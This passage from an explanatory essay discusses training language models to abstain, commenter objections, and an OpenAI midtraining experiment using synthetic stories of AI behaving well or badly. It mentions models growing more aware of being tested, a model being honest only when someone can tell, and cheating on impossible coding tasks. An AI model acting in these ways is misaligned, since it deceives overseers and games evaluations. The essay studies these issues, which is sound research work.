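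For abstention training, the edge cases would be different reasons a question has no answer, and the irrelevant features would be topic, length and wording.

One commenter objected that Anthropic seemed to have done exactly this with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and that the model had become more aware of being tested. The author agreed that the attempt seemed to have backfired and called this "really bad news for alignment in general". The author suggested that the examples may have been too few and too similar in form, so the model learned to recognise them as tests. If so, more varied contexts should help, but the author was not sure how much. The exchange was about one model's history, not a controlled experiment, so the cause of the model's greater awareness remains uncertain.

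A second objection was that the relevant dimensions of text are hard to define. A fork's tines are easy to count, but there is no obvious scale from ordinary questions to nonsensical ones. Text can also vary in so many ways that covering even a slightly larger range might take vastly more data.

The author replied that nobody fully understands these dimensions, and added that a model may represent "honesty-when-someone-can-tell" separately from "honesty-when-it-matters", so training for honesty could mainly strengthen one of them. OpenAI's impossible tasks seem open to this problem. They are always graded with the knowledge that the image is missing, so a model that is honest only when someone can tell would earn the same reward as one that is always honest.

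Another commenter doubted that developers could generate good enough examples. The commenter argued that a process that reliably produced new situations and the right action for each could be used directly to choose actions, while training on crude examples would not help much. The author answered that training is more efficient and builds the behaviour into the model. The objection is weaker for unanswerable questions, because deleting an image takes almost no effort and creates both the situation and the correct response.

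### Stories about AI and later training

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) describes a controlled experiment with another kind of artificial material. The researchers made three versions of a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini. They trained one on 230,000 synthetic documents, including invented news articles, lectures and film plots, in which an AI system faced a choice and behaved well. They trained another on the same number of documents in which the AI behaved badly. They omitted this stage for the third version. The stage is called midtraining because it comes between pretraining and later training.

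All three versions then had the same reasoning training, including reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and other questions with checkable answers. None had safety training, which could have hidden or magnified the documents' effect.

On multiple-choice questions about situations like those in the documents, the version trained on good behaviour scored highest and the one trained on bad behaviour scored lowest, as expected. The differences were smaller on questions from a textbook, which were slightly less like the documents. In seven chat tests, the versions trained on good and bad behaviour scored about the same on all but two, and the version trained on bad behaviour did better on one of those two. In tests of the models as agents, the three versions' average scores did not differ significantly. These tests included programming problems with impossible requirements, which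 a model could pass only by cheating.

On tests other than the multiple-choice questions, additional reinforcement learning changed the scores more than the documents did. Both versions that had trained on documents did at least as well as the third version in every chat test. OpenAI suggests that the documents may have helped by making alignment more prominent to the model, whichever behaviour they described.

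This is a reason to doubt that artificial text about good behaviour will have broad effects, but it is only indirect evidence about impossible tasks. The documents described what other AI systems did, whereas OpenAI rewarded GPT-5 for its own replies. That is reinforcement learning, which had the larger effect in this experiment. The researchers also tried only one set of documents, acknowledge that 340 million tokens may have been too few, and did not check whether the documents had made the models more aware of being tested.

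The order of training may also affect abstention. If a developer first teaches a model to admit ignorance and then rewards only right answers, the second stage could undo the first, much as ordinary reinforcement fine-tuning reduced refusals in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*. OpenAI's three-version design could test this. A developer could train versions of one model with impossible tasks early, late or not at all, have each version reply to the same recorded conversations, and compare their errors to see what the tasks contributed.
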